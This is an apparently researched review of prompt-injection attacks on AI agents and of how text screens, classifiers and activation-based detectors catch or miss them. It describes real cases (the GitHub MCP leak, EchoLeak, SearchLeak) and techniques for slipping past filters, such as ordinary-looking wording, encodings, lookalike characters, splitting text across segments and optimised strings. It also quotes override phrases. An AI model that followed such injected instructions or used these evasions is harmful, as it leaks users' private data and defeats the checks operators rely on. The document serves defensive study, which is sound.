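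An attack that disrupts the task may be noticeable because the answer is wrong or missing. One that preserves the task gives the user a correct answer but also does something else, such as sending a report to the attacker as well as to the user's supervisor. The most awkward attacks for a detector preserve the task and change only content. Chang and colleagues generated an example in which the agent answers correctly and adds a sentence that refers the user to the attacker for technical support. Neither a check on actions nor a check on task completion would catch it.

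In the GitHub case, the attack also left the user's task in place. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in repositories, and anyone can report a problem with a public one by opening an "issue". In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs describes planting instructions in such an issue. A user then asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read that issue, fetched data from the user's private repositories, and published it in a proposed code change on the public repository. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

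The evidence of an attack was that the user had asked about one public repository and information from private ones ended up in it. Nobody had tampered with the tools, and reading repositories and proposing changes are normal steps for an agent that works on GitHub. Invariant Labs propose a rule that an agent may open only one repository per session. Software can enforce this by comparing the repository named in each call, without reading the issue, but the rule would also block legitimate work that involves two repositories. Invariant Labs add that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, but they give no figures, and they sell software that enforces rules like this one.

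Chang and colleagues label the GitHub attack on-topic because it runs through the workflow the user authorised. This seems to conflict with their rules for automatic labelling, under which sharing a platform or a tool is not enough. Language models also have trouble judging topic relation. The researchers had four GPT models label 1,049 attacks from existing test suites, and the newer models did better than the oldest mainly on topic relation and task completion. In one case a user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the injected instruction was to make a separate transfer that would disclose a subscription. GPT-5.6 Luna called this on-topic because both were payments, but the human labellers disagreed. An operator who relies on a detector for off-topic instructions will have to decide what counts as part of each topic.

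A small experiment suggests that these properties affect real defences. None of 40 attacks on office tasks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna. After another model rewrote them to be conditional, on-topic and aimed only at content, seven (17.5%) succeeded when no defence was added.

| Added defence | Rewritten attacks that succeeded, of 40 | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task masked | 8 | Not stated |
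| A small trained text classifier | 3 | 40% |
| PromptArmor, which has a language model find and remove injected instructions | 3 | 90% |
| CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data and checks tool calls against policies | 1 | 27.5% |

MELON's failure fits the prediction about conditional attacks, although eight successes and seven are practically the same result. The rewriting could change the user's task as well as the attack, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the three properties. It does show that a perfect score on the original 40 was weak evidence of performance against attacks with other properties. Nineteen of the 144 possible pairs of categories appear in none of the nine benchmarks examined.

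### Families of wording

Most older taxonomies sort attacks by technique, goal or route of delivery, often mixing several of these. In PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis classify injections only by how the attacker constructed the text. They started from a fixed request, such as getting an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outsider, and worked out what else in the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. In their simplified account, a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction, each based on a different part of the text. Each part gives one family of attacks, and the six families divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

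They then merged twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack texts. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 of them and quoted the words behind each label. One of the researchers labelled 300 of these without seeing the model's answers and chose exactly the same families as the model for 87.3% of them. About half of the labelled texts come from benchmarks. The rest come from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by several defences and could adjust their attempts.

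| Family | What the attacker changes | Share of benchmark texts | Share of contest texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with a fake system notice | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is, for example by encoding it | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, for example a claim of urgency | 29% | 67% |
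| Scenario framing | The situation, for example by declaring it a game | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8% | 12% |

A text can belong to several families, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Obfuscation is far more common in the contest submissions than in the benchmarks, and the gap remains large after correcting for labelling errors, which lowers the contest figure to about 63%. A text screen trained on benchmark attacks would therefore have few examples of obfuscation, which attackers readily try against a defended system. The shares don't show which techniques work, because only 1.4% of the distinct contest submissions achieved their objective.

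PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. Hiding an instruction in a web page's comments counts as delivery, because the model still receives ordinary text, while using invisible Unicode counts as obfuscation. These omissions matter in practice. Damianakis and Psounis classified thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found that none needed more than three families and that much of the ingenuity lay in the delivery.

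The tests in PIAtlas don't depend on the user's task or the system's trust policy either. The email about the contract would count as instruction manipulation with social engineering, because it contains a plain instruction and a reason to comply. The same email would also count if it came from a supplier whom the manager had told to ask for the contract, so a detector can't treat membership of a family as proof of an attack.

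Both groups classify the PDF that got Claude to run an encoded command. Damianakis and Psounis record the encoding, the direct order to run the command, and a false claim that the computer was a sandbox for security tests. The nine dimensions cover the encoding but not the false claim. They also cover the fact that the command looked like part of the setup the user had requested, so a check for off-topic instructions would not have helped.

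PIAtlas is more useful to someone who trains or tests a text screen, because it shows which styles of attack are missing from the examples and helps generate new ones. The nine dimensions are more useful to an operator choosing detectors for a particular deployment, because they let the operator rule some attacks out. For example, if an assistant keeps nothing between tasks, an injection can't plant a false memory in it, so its operator doesn't need a detector that monitors memory writes. The nine dimensions aren't complete, and Chang and colleagues suggest that agents which process images or pass messages to each other may need further ones.

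## Why do screens that read only the text miss these attacks?

A text screen is the easiest detector to add to a deployment. It checks each email or web page before the model processes it, and it needs no access to the model's internals, the user's task or the tools. Some screens look for known phrases, some use a small classifier trained on examples, and some prompt a general-purpose language model. But all of them have to classify the supplier's request for the contract from a few polite sentences.

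### Rules and statistics

The simplest screen is a list of patterns, such as phrases that cancel earlier instructions or ask for the system prompt. The open-source tool prompt-shield began this way. The tool's developer, Munirathinam (2026), tested its rules in *Beyond Pattern Matching* on 8,276 attack texts from three public collections not used to write the rules. The rules caught 63% overall. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly override earlier instructions and about 99% of attempts to extract data, which often contain giveaways such as web addresses and account identifiers. They caught about 37% of injections that read like legitimate requests.

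Munirathinam calls this low rate of 37% a structural ceiling for pattern matching, but it isn't a precise ceiling because it averages results that ranged from 12% to 75%. Still, a rule needs some word or symbol that attacks contain and legitimate messages mostly lack, and an attack phrased as a polite request may contain none.

The paper also tests methods from other fields that don't need an exact match. One is the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which geneticists use to find stretches that two DNA or protein sequences share despite mutations. Here it compares a text with 187 known attack phrases. Each identical word adds 3 points, each synonym from a prepared list adds 2, and each mismatch or extra word subtracts 1. A four-word attack phrase scores 12 if someone repeats it exactly and 8 if synonyms replace every word, which may still be enough to raise an alarm.

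This raised the number of attacks caught in deepset, a public collection, from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no false alarms on 56 harmless texts. On a harder set of 339 harmless sentences, false alarms rose from 3 to 13. The method also works only if attackers don't consult the public synonym list. When 20 attacks were rewritten with words outside the list, all of them got through.

Another method looks for a change of author, since an attacker who inserts instructions into someone else's document may write in a different style. The detector measures nine features, such as sentence length and the share of capital letters, in overlapping windows of 50 tokens, and raises an alarm if neighbouring windows differ too much. On documents that Munirathinam had generated with this method in mind, adding it to the rules raised the number of attacks caught from 24 to all 30. On 50 new business documents,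 where the injected sentences matched the tone of the rest, the method alone caught none of the 30 attacks. Combined with the rules and the alignment method, it caught 22 and flagged two of the 20 clean documents. The supplier's email would have even less variation in style to detect, because one person wrote all of it.

### Classifiers and language models as readers

A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from labelled examples to score texts, and the operator chooses the score at which to block. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, both start from small Microsoft models in the DeBERTa family. PIGuard and the security company Protect AI's classifiers also use DeBERTa. Microsoft runs its own classifiers in Copilot to catch what it calls cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA).

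Classifiers can recognise paraphrases that no rule anticipated, but their results vary greatly with the attacks in the test. *Prompt Guard*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation, reports that Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.3% of attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. On the deepset dataset, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.24 out of 1. If it raised no false alarms there, it caught about 13% of the attacks.

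*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead screens data with a general-purpose language model. The model first checks whether a piece of data contains an injection and, if so, copies out the injected words. A program then finds those words in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent can still use the rest, which is more useful than rejecting a whole email over one sentence.

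They tested this on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the screen. Without a defence, at least one of four attacks succeeded for 54.5% of the attacker's goals, and with the screen, none succeeded for any goal. The screen missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and flagged 0.56% of clean ones. So a model that often follows injections can still recognise them when asked to look for them.

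How well this screening works depends on the model that does it. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the injections until its instructions included a definition of prompt injection. With the definition, it missed 16%, but its false alarm rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results when it answered directly and missed 76% of injections when it reasoned first. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family had error rates close to zero.

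All four attacks used obvious templates, such as an order to ignore previous instructions or a fake system heading. PromptArmor was less effective against Chang and colleagues' conditional, on-topic attacks. Shi and colleagues suggest that the screening model can use the user's task to detect a mismatch. That could help with the contract request, but the screen would then be using more than the text.

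### EchoLeak

In the EchoLeak attack, a commercial filter missed instructions that looked like ordinary mail. Aim Labs developed the attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The vulnerability was completely fixed in May and publicly disclosed on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711 (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

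The attack began with an email from outside the company. Its instructions addressed the employee who received it and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia reports that this was enough to get past Microsoft's XPIA classifiers. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifiers would have flagged a crude version that addressed Copilot and told it to ignore its instructions.

The employee did not have to open the email. When someone asks Copilot a question, it retrieves relevant material from that person's mail, files and chats and adds it to the model's input. Aim Labs wrote a long email that repeated the instructions under many headings, such as staff onboarding and leave of absence, so that it would match many ordinary questions. Once Copilot had retrieved the email alongside internal data, the model followed the email's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in its input and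 putting it into a web address in its answer.

Copilot had further safeguards on its output. One removed links to outside sites but missed those written in an alternative notation. The same notation worked for images, which a browser loads without a click. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request, so the data could leave through it. Copilot also normally names the sources of its answers, but the email asked its "recipient" never to mention the email, and Copilot left it out of the sources.

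The output safeguards failed because of specific gaps that engineers could find and close. The input filter's task is harder because honest emails are full of instructions to their recipients. Ravia, whose company sells guardrails for such systems, says this email is difficult but not impossible to detect, and that the main warning sign is its reference to information outside the email. A better text screen might well have flagged an outsider's request for the most sensitive information available. The contract request is milder because it names one document that a supplier has a plausible reason to discuss.

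### SearchLeak

A year later, Copilot's output safeguards failed again. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on Copilot's enterprise search that began with a link to Microsoft's own website. The link contained text for the search box, and Copilot treated that text as a prompt. If an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched their mail and put an email's title, which might include a security code, into an image address.

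Copilot was supposed to neutralise such output by making the browser display it as plain text, but it did this only after the answer was complete. The browser requested the image earlier, while the answer was still arriving. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list, and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it. The Next Web reports that the flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June.

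SearchLeak is weaker evidence about text screens than EchoLeak, because Varonis doesn't name an input classifier that failed. But a screen that checks only incoming mail and documents would never have received the injected text, which arrived as the user's own search. Much of its wording was also normal for a search, since employees may legitimately ask Copilot to search their mail. The part about the image was less normal, and Varonis recommends watching for search links that contain web-page code or instructions to put data in image addresses, which a simple rule can do.

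### When the deciding fact is not in the text

Whether an email is an attack may depend on what the user asked for, which the email doesn't contain. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested the original Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on their 4,200 pairs of emails. One email in each pair falsely claims that the assistant has permission to act. Both classifiers received only the emails, not the user's instructions.

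The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen email with a false claim a higher score than a randomly chosen email without one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5. Because AUROC compares scores directly, a badly chosen threshold for blocking can't explain a poor result.

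Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. Prompt Guard rated the neutral emails as slightly more suspicious than those with false claims.

The researchers had removed the clues that such classifiers usually rely on. They banned override phrases, kept the two emails within 15 words of each other in length, and required both to mention an assistant or automated reply. One clause still differed, so a classifier trained on similar pairs could probably learn to recognise claims of permission, but it could not learn which claims were true. Some companies do let assistants acknowledge expense reports, and a classifier that flagged every mention of such a policy would block their mail.

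OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch fully developed attacks, because recognising one becomes as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. Its example is a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, an email about restructuring that mixed plausible office tasks with a claim that the assistant had full authorisation to process employee profiles. In tests, the attack worked half the time when the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee process.

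Training the assistant's model against injections did not solve the problem in the paired-email experiment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama-3.3-70B with SecAlign-70B, a version Meta had trained to resist injections. The table shows how often each sent an email.

| What the user allowed | Email | Llama-3.3-70B | SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| Reading only | False claim of permission | 54.0% | 88.2% |
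| Replying | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replying | False claim of permission | 97.7% | 99.8% |

The right rate under the read-only request was zero, so the trained model did much worse. The researchers suggest that its training may have taught it to resist only injections with a recognisable form. Its behaviour may instead reflect an assumption that outside content should never lead to an action, even though the operator's instructions in this test allowed sending when appropriate.

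Neither explanation fully accounts for why the model sent *more* emails, and the experiment covers only one such model. Other training, such as the instruction-hierarchy methods, has made models more robust.

The training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. On 4,300 injections from the LLMail-Inject contest, neither model sent an email. When asked to summarise the mail and flag anything suspicious, the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. An operator who wants the assistant to warn people about attacks as well as ignore them would need to test for both.

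### Text that the screen can't read or reads in pieces

Sometimes the text does contain the evidence, but in a form that the agent can read and the screen can't. Reddy and Gujral mention instructions in base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A screen that searches for a list of English phrases will miss them. A screen can decode such text before checking it, but only if its developers anticipated the encoding.

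A screen can also miss an attack because it covers fewer languages than the model it protects. Munirathinam notes that rules written for one language miss attacks in others. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists eight languages for the larger classifier, and many large models can follow instructions in more. None of these results shows how often such a mismatch lets an attack through.

Small changes to spelling could also hide a known attack from some screens. These screens compare a text's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with the embeddings of known attacks. While developing EchoLeak, Aim Labs altered texts by swapping letters for similar-looking symbols and adding random characters. In one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, below the similarity between the phrases "greeting card messages" and "exploring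 philosophy of science". Aim Labs was studying how Copilot retrieves emails, but a screen that relies on embeddings could fail to recognize an altered attack for the same reason. To resist some tricks of this kind, such as extra spaces inside words, Meta modified how Prompt Guard 2 divides text into tokens.

Input length is another limit. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* lists a maximum input of 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. An attacker can then split an instruction between two segments. Overlapping the segments would help if the two halves are close together, but not if they are pages apart or in separate documents, as in the attack on Devin.

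Conditional instructions are a smaller problem for text screens than for detectors that run the agent and watch what happens, because the condition is in the text whether or not it has been met. They are still hard to screen for because ordinary business mail is also full of conditions. The small classifier that Chang and colleagues tested stopped some conditional attacks, but with it in place the agent failed at most of its users' tasks.

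### Narrow training data

A classifier may also miss an attack because its training data contained nothing like it. Ravia says that good collections of real injections are scarce, while attacks can vary in topic, phrasing, tone and language. EchoLeak's email was written in a style that Microsoft's classifiers evidently handled badly.

*InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives some idea of how much the training data matters. Li and Liu developed the classifier PIGuard, originally called InjecGuard, using 20 public datasets that contained few attacks in some common formats, such as spreadsheet files. So they had a language model generate examples in 17 formats, including emails, log files and web pages. These examples made up only 435 of the roughly 77,000 final training texts, but the share of test attacks that the classifier caught rose from 70.2% to 76.0%.

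More varied training data should therefore help with encodings, unusual formats and requests that seem meant for a human reader. But the classifier still won't have the user's request or the company's rules on contracts. If an email is an attack in one deployment and an identical email is harmless in another, a classifier that receives only the email must get one of them wrong.

Adding those 435 texts also had a cost. The classifier became more likely to flag harmless sentences that contained suspicious words.

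### Harmless text with suspicious words

The word "ignore" is so common in injections that a classifier may treat it as evidence of an attack, even when a programmer is only asking whether it is safe to ignore a warning message. Li and Liu found that Protect AI's classifier gave the word very high weight in a question of this kind and flagged the question.

The NotInject test measures how often a screen wrongly flags harmless text that contains words typical of attacks. To build it, researchers compared how often words appear in attacks and in harmless text, then used a language model and three human reviewers to narrow the candidates to 113 trigger words. A model wrote 339 harmless sentences with one, two or three trigger words each, and people checked them.

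The 2024 results show the trade-off between blocking too much and too little:

| Screen | NotInject sentences correctly passed | Other harmless texts correctly passed | Attacks caught | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Prompt Guard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard, a commercial screen | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% | 710 ms |
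| Llama Guard 3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% | 787 ms |
| GPT-4o, asked to classify the text | 86.7% | 90.8% | 79.1% | 7,907 ms |
| PIGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 15 ms |

The original Prompt Guard caught almost every attack but also flagged almost every NotInject sentence, all of which are benign. Llama Guard 3 flagged few NotInject sentences but missed most attacks. Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate is very useful without the other.

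PIGuard did better because its developers looked directly for the words that biased the classifier. They ran the classifier on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They had a model write 1,000 harmless texts using combinations of those tokens, added the texts to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it classified as harmless rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

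Newer screens make this mistake less often. Mozilla.ai reports a false positive rate of 3.2% for Prompt Guard 2 on NotInject, compared with 99.1% for the original Prompt Guard. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports no false positives for its own LLaDA-Guard or for Google's ShieldGemma. Another model, Granite, flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three, so the words still influenced it.

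A screen that scores well on NotInject may still flag harmless prompts in use. The test sentences are short and general, and Li and Liu warn that they may not represent specialised fields such as medicine or finance. *CAPTURE* (2025) partly addresses this gap by placing trigger words in harmless prompts on six specific subjects.

Harmless requests to agents can also resemble attacks without containing an obvious trigger word. The rules in prompt-shield flagged three of the 339 NotInject sentences but 56 of 176 harmless requests in AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Munirathinam attributes the AgentHarm false positives to combinations of action verbs and administrative terms, which also appear in harmless requests.

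When a screen wrongly flags clean text, the user's task can fail. In the AgentDojo tests by Shi and colleagues, Protect AI's classifier flagged 28.4% of clean tool results and missed 22.0% of contaminated ones. Under attack, the agent completed 64.3% of users' tasks with no defence and only 29.7% with this screen. The screen lowered the attack success rate from 54.5% to 18.9%, but many users would find an assistant that fails this often close to useless. And if the manager's assistant drops a supplier's email because it contains the word "override", the summary will be incomplete even though there was no attack.

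### Cheap protection against crude attacks

Crude attacks are still worth blocking because very obvious injection templates succeeded for more than half of the attacker's goals against an undefended GPT-4.1 agent. PIGuard takes around 15 milliseconds to check a text, roughly a five-hundredth of the time GPT-4o took, so it is fast enough to run on every email. An operator could then send only doubtful texts to a slower, more accurate model.

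Rules can be very effective when attackers write in a familiar style. prompt-shield's rules caught 978 of 1,000 submissions to LLMail-Inject, most of which openly tried to override the assistant's instructions. (That sample contained no harmless emails, so it gives no false positive rate.)

Combining different kinds of screen can also catch attacks that one kind misses. Of 20 short override attacks, prompt-shield's rules and alignment method together caught 14. With a trained classifier added, they caught all 20.

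A screen can also track near misses, because an attacker who is testing variations may send many messages that each score just below the blocking threshold. prompt-shield can count these for each source and lower the threshold for any source that sends too many. In one test, it let through ten messages that scored 0.65 against a threshold of 0.7, then blocked an eleventh that scored 0.63. A message with the same score from another source still passed. This works against someone who probes repeatedly from one account, but it won't stop a supplier who sends a single polite email.

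## Can the model's own behaviour or internal state reveal an injection?

Unlike text screens, some detectors observe how an email affects a model that processes it. They look for signs that something in the email has taken control of the model. These signs may appear in the model's behaviour, such as a dropped task or a tool call that doesn't depend on the user's request, or in its internal activations.

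### A task with a known answer

*Known-answer detection*, which dates from a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima, gives a model a trivial task alongside the suspect text and checks whether it still does the task:

1. The detector generates a random secret string, for example seven letters.
2. It writes an instruction to repeat the string once and ignore the text that follows, and puts the suspect text after it.
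3. A language model, which need not be the agent's own, processes both together.
4. If the secret string is missing from the output, the detector flags the text.

The method assumes that an injection strong enough to take over the agent will also displace this small task. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found it more effective than the other early detectors, but it missed attacks that did not override the detection instruction. The supplier's polite request for the contract would probably escape detection for this reason, since a model told to repeat seven letters and ignore the rest would likely still repeat them. *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that the weakness is structural and that fine-tuning can't easily remove it.

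Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, nevertheless improved the method by fine-tuning the detecting model to be *more* vulnerable to injections. A gullible model drops the secret string more readily, which makes it a more sensitive detector. The training works as follows:

1. From 500 summarisation tasks, the researchers pick one as the attacker's task and treat the others as users' tasks.
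2. Keeping the detecting model fixed, they search for a string of characters to insert before the attacker's instruction. The best string makes the detecting model repeat the secret while the application's model obeys the attacker.
3. Keeping these attacks fixed, they train the detecting model to omit the secret when the text is contaminated and repeat it when the text is clean.
4. They go through this cycle three times.

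In step 3, the training minimises

−mean ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x_c)) + β · mean ℓ(k, g(s ‖ x_t))

Here g(s ‖ x) is the detecting model's output for the instruction s followed by the text x, and k is the secret. The loss ℓ is small when the output is close to k. The term with the minus sign favours a large loss on contaminated texts x_c, and the other term favours a small loss on clean texts x_t. The weight β, which the researchers set to 1, balances false alarms against misses.

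Tests of the detector used seven ordinary language tasks, such as spam detection and grammar correction, each serving as both the user's task and the attacker's. The detector raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of attacks of each of the nine kinds tested. A check took about 1.6 seconds, or 0.7 seconds with a one-billion-parameter model that was nearly as accurate.

DataSentinel still assumes that the attacker's text contains an instruction to do a different task. When the user and the attacker both wanted sentiment analysis, an attack optimised against the detector evaded it 87% of the time. The attacker then only has to change the data so that the user's task gives the wrong result. The buyer's false claim about refund policy also contains nothing that would distract a model from repeating seven letters.

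A model that is easily swayed by injected instructions can also overreact to harmless text. In Wang and colleagues' tests for AgentWatcher, adding DataSentinel cut a web agent's success rate on benign tasks from 99% to 42%. When the model had to find a passage in long documents, success fell from 100% to 8%. This problem did not appear in Liu and colleagues' tests, which used short, clean texts.

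### Masking the user's task

A tool call that the agent would make whatever the user had asked for is suspicious. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, turn this idea into a test that runs before each tool call goes ahead:

1. The detector collects everything the agent's tools have returned so far into one text.
2. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one, to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
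3. It runs the agent's model on this masked input and stores any tool calls the model proposes.
4. It compares the calls from the normal run with all the stored ones, using embeddings of their descriptions. If any pair has a similarity above 0.8, it stops the agent.

Comparing against *all* the stored calls matters because the normal run may do the user's task first and the attacker's later. The detector also ignores some details that may vary between runs. For an email, it compares the recipient but not the wording.

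In symbols, the assumption is that under a successful attack

P(next action | user's task, earlier actions, tool results) ≈ P(next action | tool results)

while a legitimate action depends strongly on the user's task. The contract request fits this well. With the manager's request masked, the model would probably still try to find the contract and send it to the supplier's colleague. If the normal run proposes the same email, the two calls match, and polite wording doesn't help the attacker.

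On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%. It also reduced benign task success from 80.41% to 68.04%. Repeating the user's request in the normal prompt raised benign task success to 76.29%, with an attack success rate of 0.32%.

MELON stopped nine attack-free tasks, a false positive rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks and not errors. But they still seem to be errors, because some users do keep their to-do lists online. MELON masks the user's request, so it can't detect that the user permitted the instructions.

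The assumption fails when an injection does harm without causing matching tool calls in the two runs. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models. In 73% of them, the harm was in the agent's answer, which might, for example, persuade the user to make an expensive purchase. In most of the others, the two runs made different calls because the normal run already had the information it needed, or made it up. An email that makes the agent leave late deliveries out of a summary would pass, since it adds no tool call. An injection that changes the account number in a payment the user requested would probably pass too, because the masked run has no payment to make. Conditional injections can pass if masking removes the condition.

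The word "provable" in MELON's title refers to a version that averages the results of many masked runs with different neutral prompts, whereas the main tests used a single masked run. The paper shows that the chance of a false alarm in the averaged version is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), where n is the number of runs, θ the alarm threshold and μ the average similarity for harmless actions. With 100 runs, a threshold of 0.5 and an average of 0.3, this gives about 3 in 10,000. But the bound requires the runs to err independently, and runs of one model on one text are likely to make the same mistakes.

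### Attention moving away from the user's instruction

MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, while a detector that reads the model's internal state can use the run the agent already makes.

*Attention Tracker* (2024) uses the model's attention weights, which the model computes in many components called heads. In some heads, an injection shifts attention from the user's instruction to the injected text, which the paper calls the distraction effect.

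To find these heads, Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, follow the original method with 30 normal sentences and 30 that contain a crude order to ignore the previous instruction. They keep a head only if its average attention to the trusted instruction is clearly higher for the normal sentences, by more than four times the sum of the two groups' standard deviations. This left 19 heads in one model and 12 in another. For a new input, they calculate each head's focus at the last position before the model responds:

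focus = A(trusted) / (A(trusted) + A(untrusted))

A is the attention to each part of the input. The detector's score is one minus the average focus, so it rises as attention moves to the outside text.

The method needs no training on real attacks, and the original paper reports that the same attention heads work across datasets. It assumes that following an injection takes attention away from the user's task. This assumption is doubtful when the injected text is on-topic or the user's task requires close reading of a long document. The right threshold may also vary between deployments. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) replaces the single threshold with a linear classifier for use in agents.

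### PVDetector and scope limits

*PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to detect requests that exceed scope limits. It checks for a pattern of activations that appears when a request conflicts with the operator's rules. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested it mainly on a recipe assistant and a travel planner, each with instructions from the operator to refuse all other requests.

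A language model processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The hidden state at the last token reflects the whole input, so PVDetector reads that one. Preparing the detector takes four steps:

1. The operator collects 30 pairs of requests. In each pair, one request is out of scope, such as asking the recipe assistant why people should recycle, and the other is in scope, such as asking how to make a cake. No attacks are needed.
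2. The model processes every request together with the operator's instructions, and the detector records the last token's hidden state at each layer.
3. At each layer *l*, the detector subtracts the in-scope hidden state from the out-of-scope one in every pair and averages the results:

   v_l = (1/N) Σ (h⁺_{i,l} − h⁻_{i,l})

N is the number of pairs, h⁺ is the out-of-scope hidden state and h⁻ is the in-scope one. The resulting direction points from "in scope" towards "out of scope".
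4. The detector measures the gap between the two groups along this direction at each layer. It keeps the layers where the gap is at least as large as in the final layer.

The random pairing in step 1 does not affect v_l, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages. The operator therefore needs two representative lists of requests but does not have to match the requests carefully in pairs.

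For a new request x, the detector calculates a score at each selected layer:

s_l(x) = h_l(x) · v_l / ‖v_l‖

Each score is the length of the hidden state's projection onto the direction. For example, if hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands, a direction of (3, 4) and a hidden state of (2, 1) would give a score of (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2, where 5 is the length of the direction. The detector approximates the area under the curve of scores across the selected layers and flags the request if the area exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that it flagged at most one of 100 harmless requests.

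They then added attacks to out-of-scope requests. Some were instructions to ignore the model's restrictions, some were claims that its original job was finished, and some combined the two. Others were strings of characters, found by an optimisation algorithm, that pushed the model to start its reply by agreeing to help. The table gives results for the recipe assistant, with ranges covering five kinds of attack on requests from two datasets.

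| Detector | False positives, Llama-3.1-8B | Attacks missed, Llama-3.1-8B | False positives, Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks missed, Qwen2.5-7B | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVDetector | 0.85% | 0% | 2.68% | 0–0.33% | 0.11 s |
| Attention Tracker | 2.36% | 0–5.33% | 3.12% | 0–27% | 1.59 s |
| DataSentinel | 40% | 3–38.67% | 37.28% | 3–38.67% | 1.45 s |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 0–98.67% | 0% | 0–98.67% | 0.05 s |
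| Protect AI | 0% | 0.67–91.33% | 0% | 1–91.33% | 0.05 s |

On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, PVDetector missed no attacks and flagged 0.34% of harmless requests. DataSentinel was designed to check outside data rather than user requests, which are normally instructions, so its false positives are weak evidence of how it performs in its intended use.

PVDetector also worked on two assistants with narrower limits. One had to keep its operator's instructions secret, and the other monitored a factory production line and could accept requests to read data but not to change it. PVDetector missed no attacks on either, with false positive rates of 1.34% and 3.67%. On the factory assistant, Attention Tracker missed 79% of the attacks based on the claim that the assistant's job was finished. The factory test is the closest to a real scope limit because the allowed and forbidden requests concern the same production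 line.

These results are impressive, but the researchers kept only out-of-scope requests that the model refused when there was no attack, so PVDetector was tested only on conflicts that the model could already recognise. The words most closely associated with the direction in Llama include "sorry", "unable" and "cannot" as well as "outside" and "irrelevant", so the direction may partly represent a tendency to refuse. OffTopicEval's disguised off-topic questions, most of which models failed to refuse, would be a much harder test.

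Many of the attacks that PVDetector caught would have failed anyway. On Qwen2.5-14B, telling the model to ignore its restrictions got it to answer at most 2.33% of the out-of-scope requests. Catching such attempts helps an operator who wants a record of them, but it isn't evidence that the detector can recognise an attack that has succeeded.

A direction built for one assistant doesn't always work for another. When the recipe assistant and the travel planner used each other's directions, PVDetector missed 3.57% of attacks on average, but on Llama it missed about a quarter of those that combined an order to ignore the restrictions with a claim that the job was finished. Each deployment should therefore have its own direction, which needs only 30 pairs to build.

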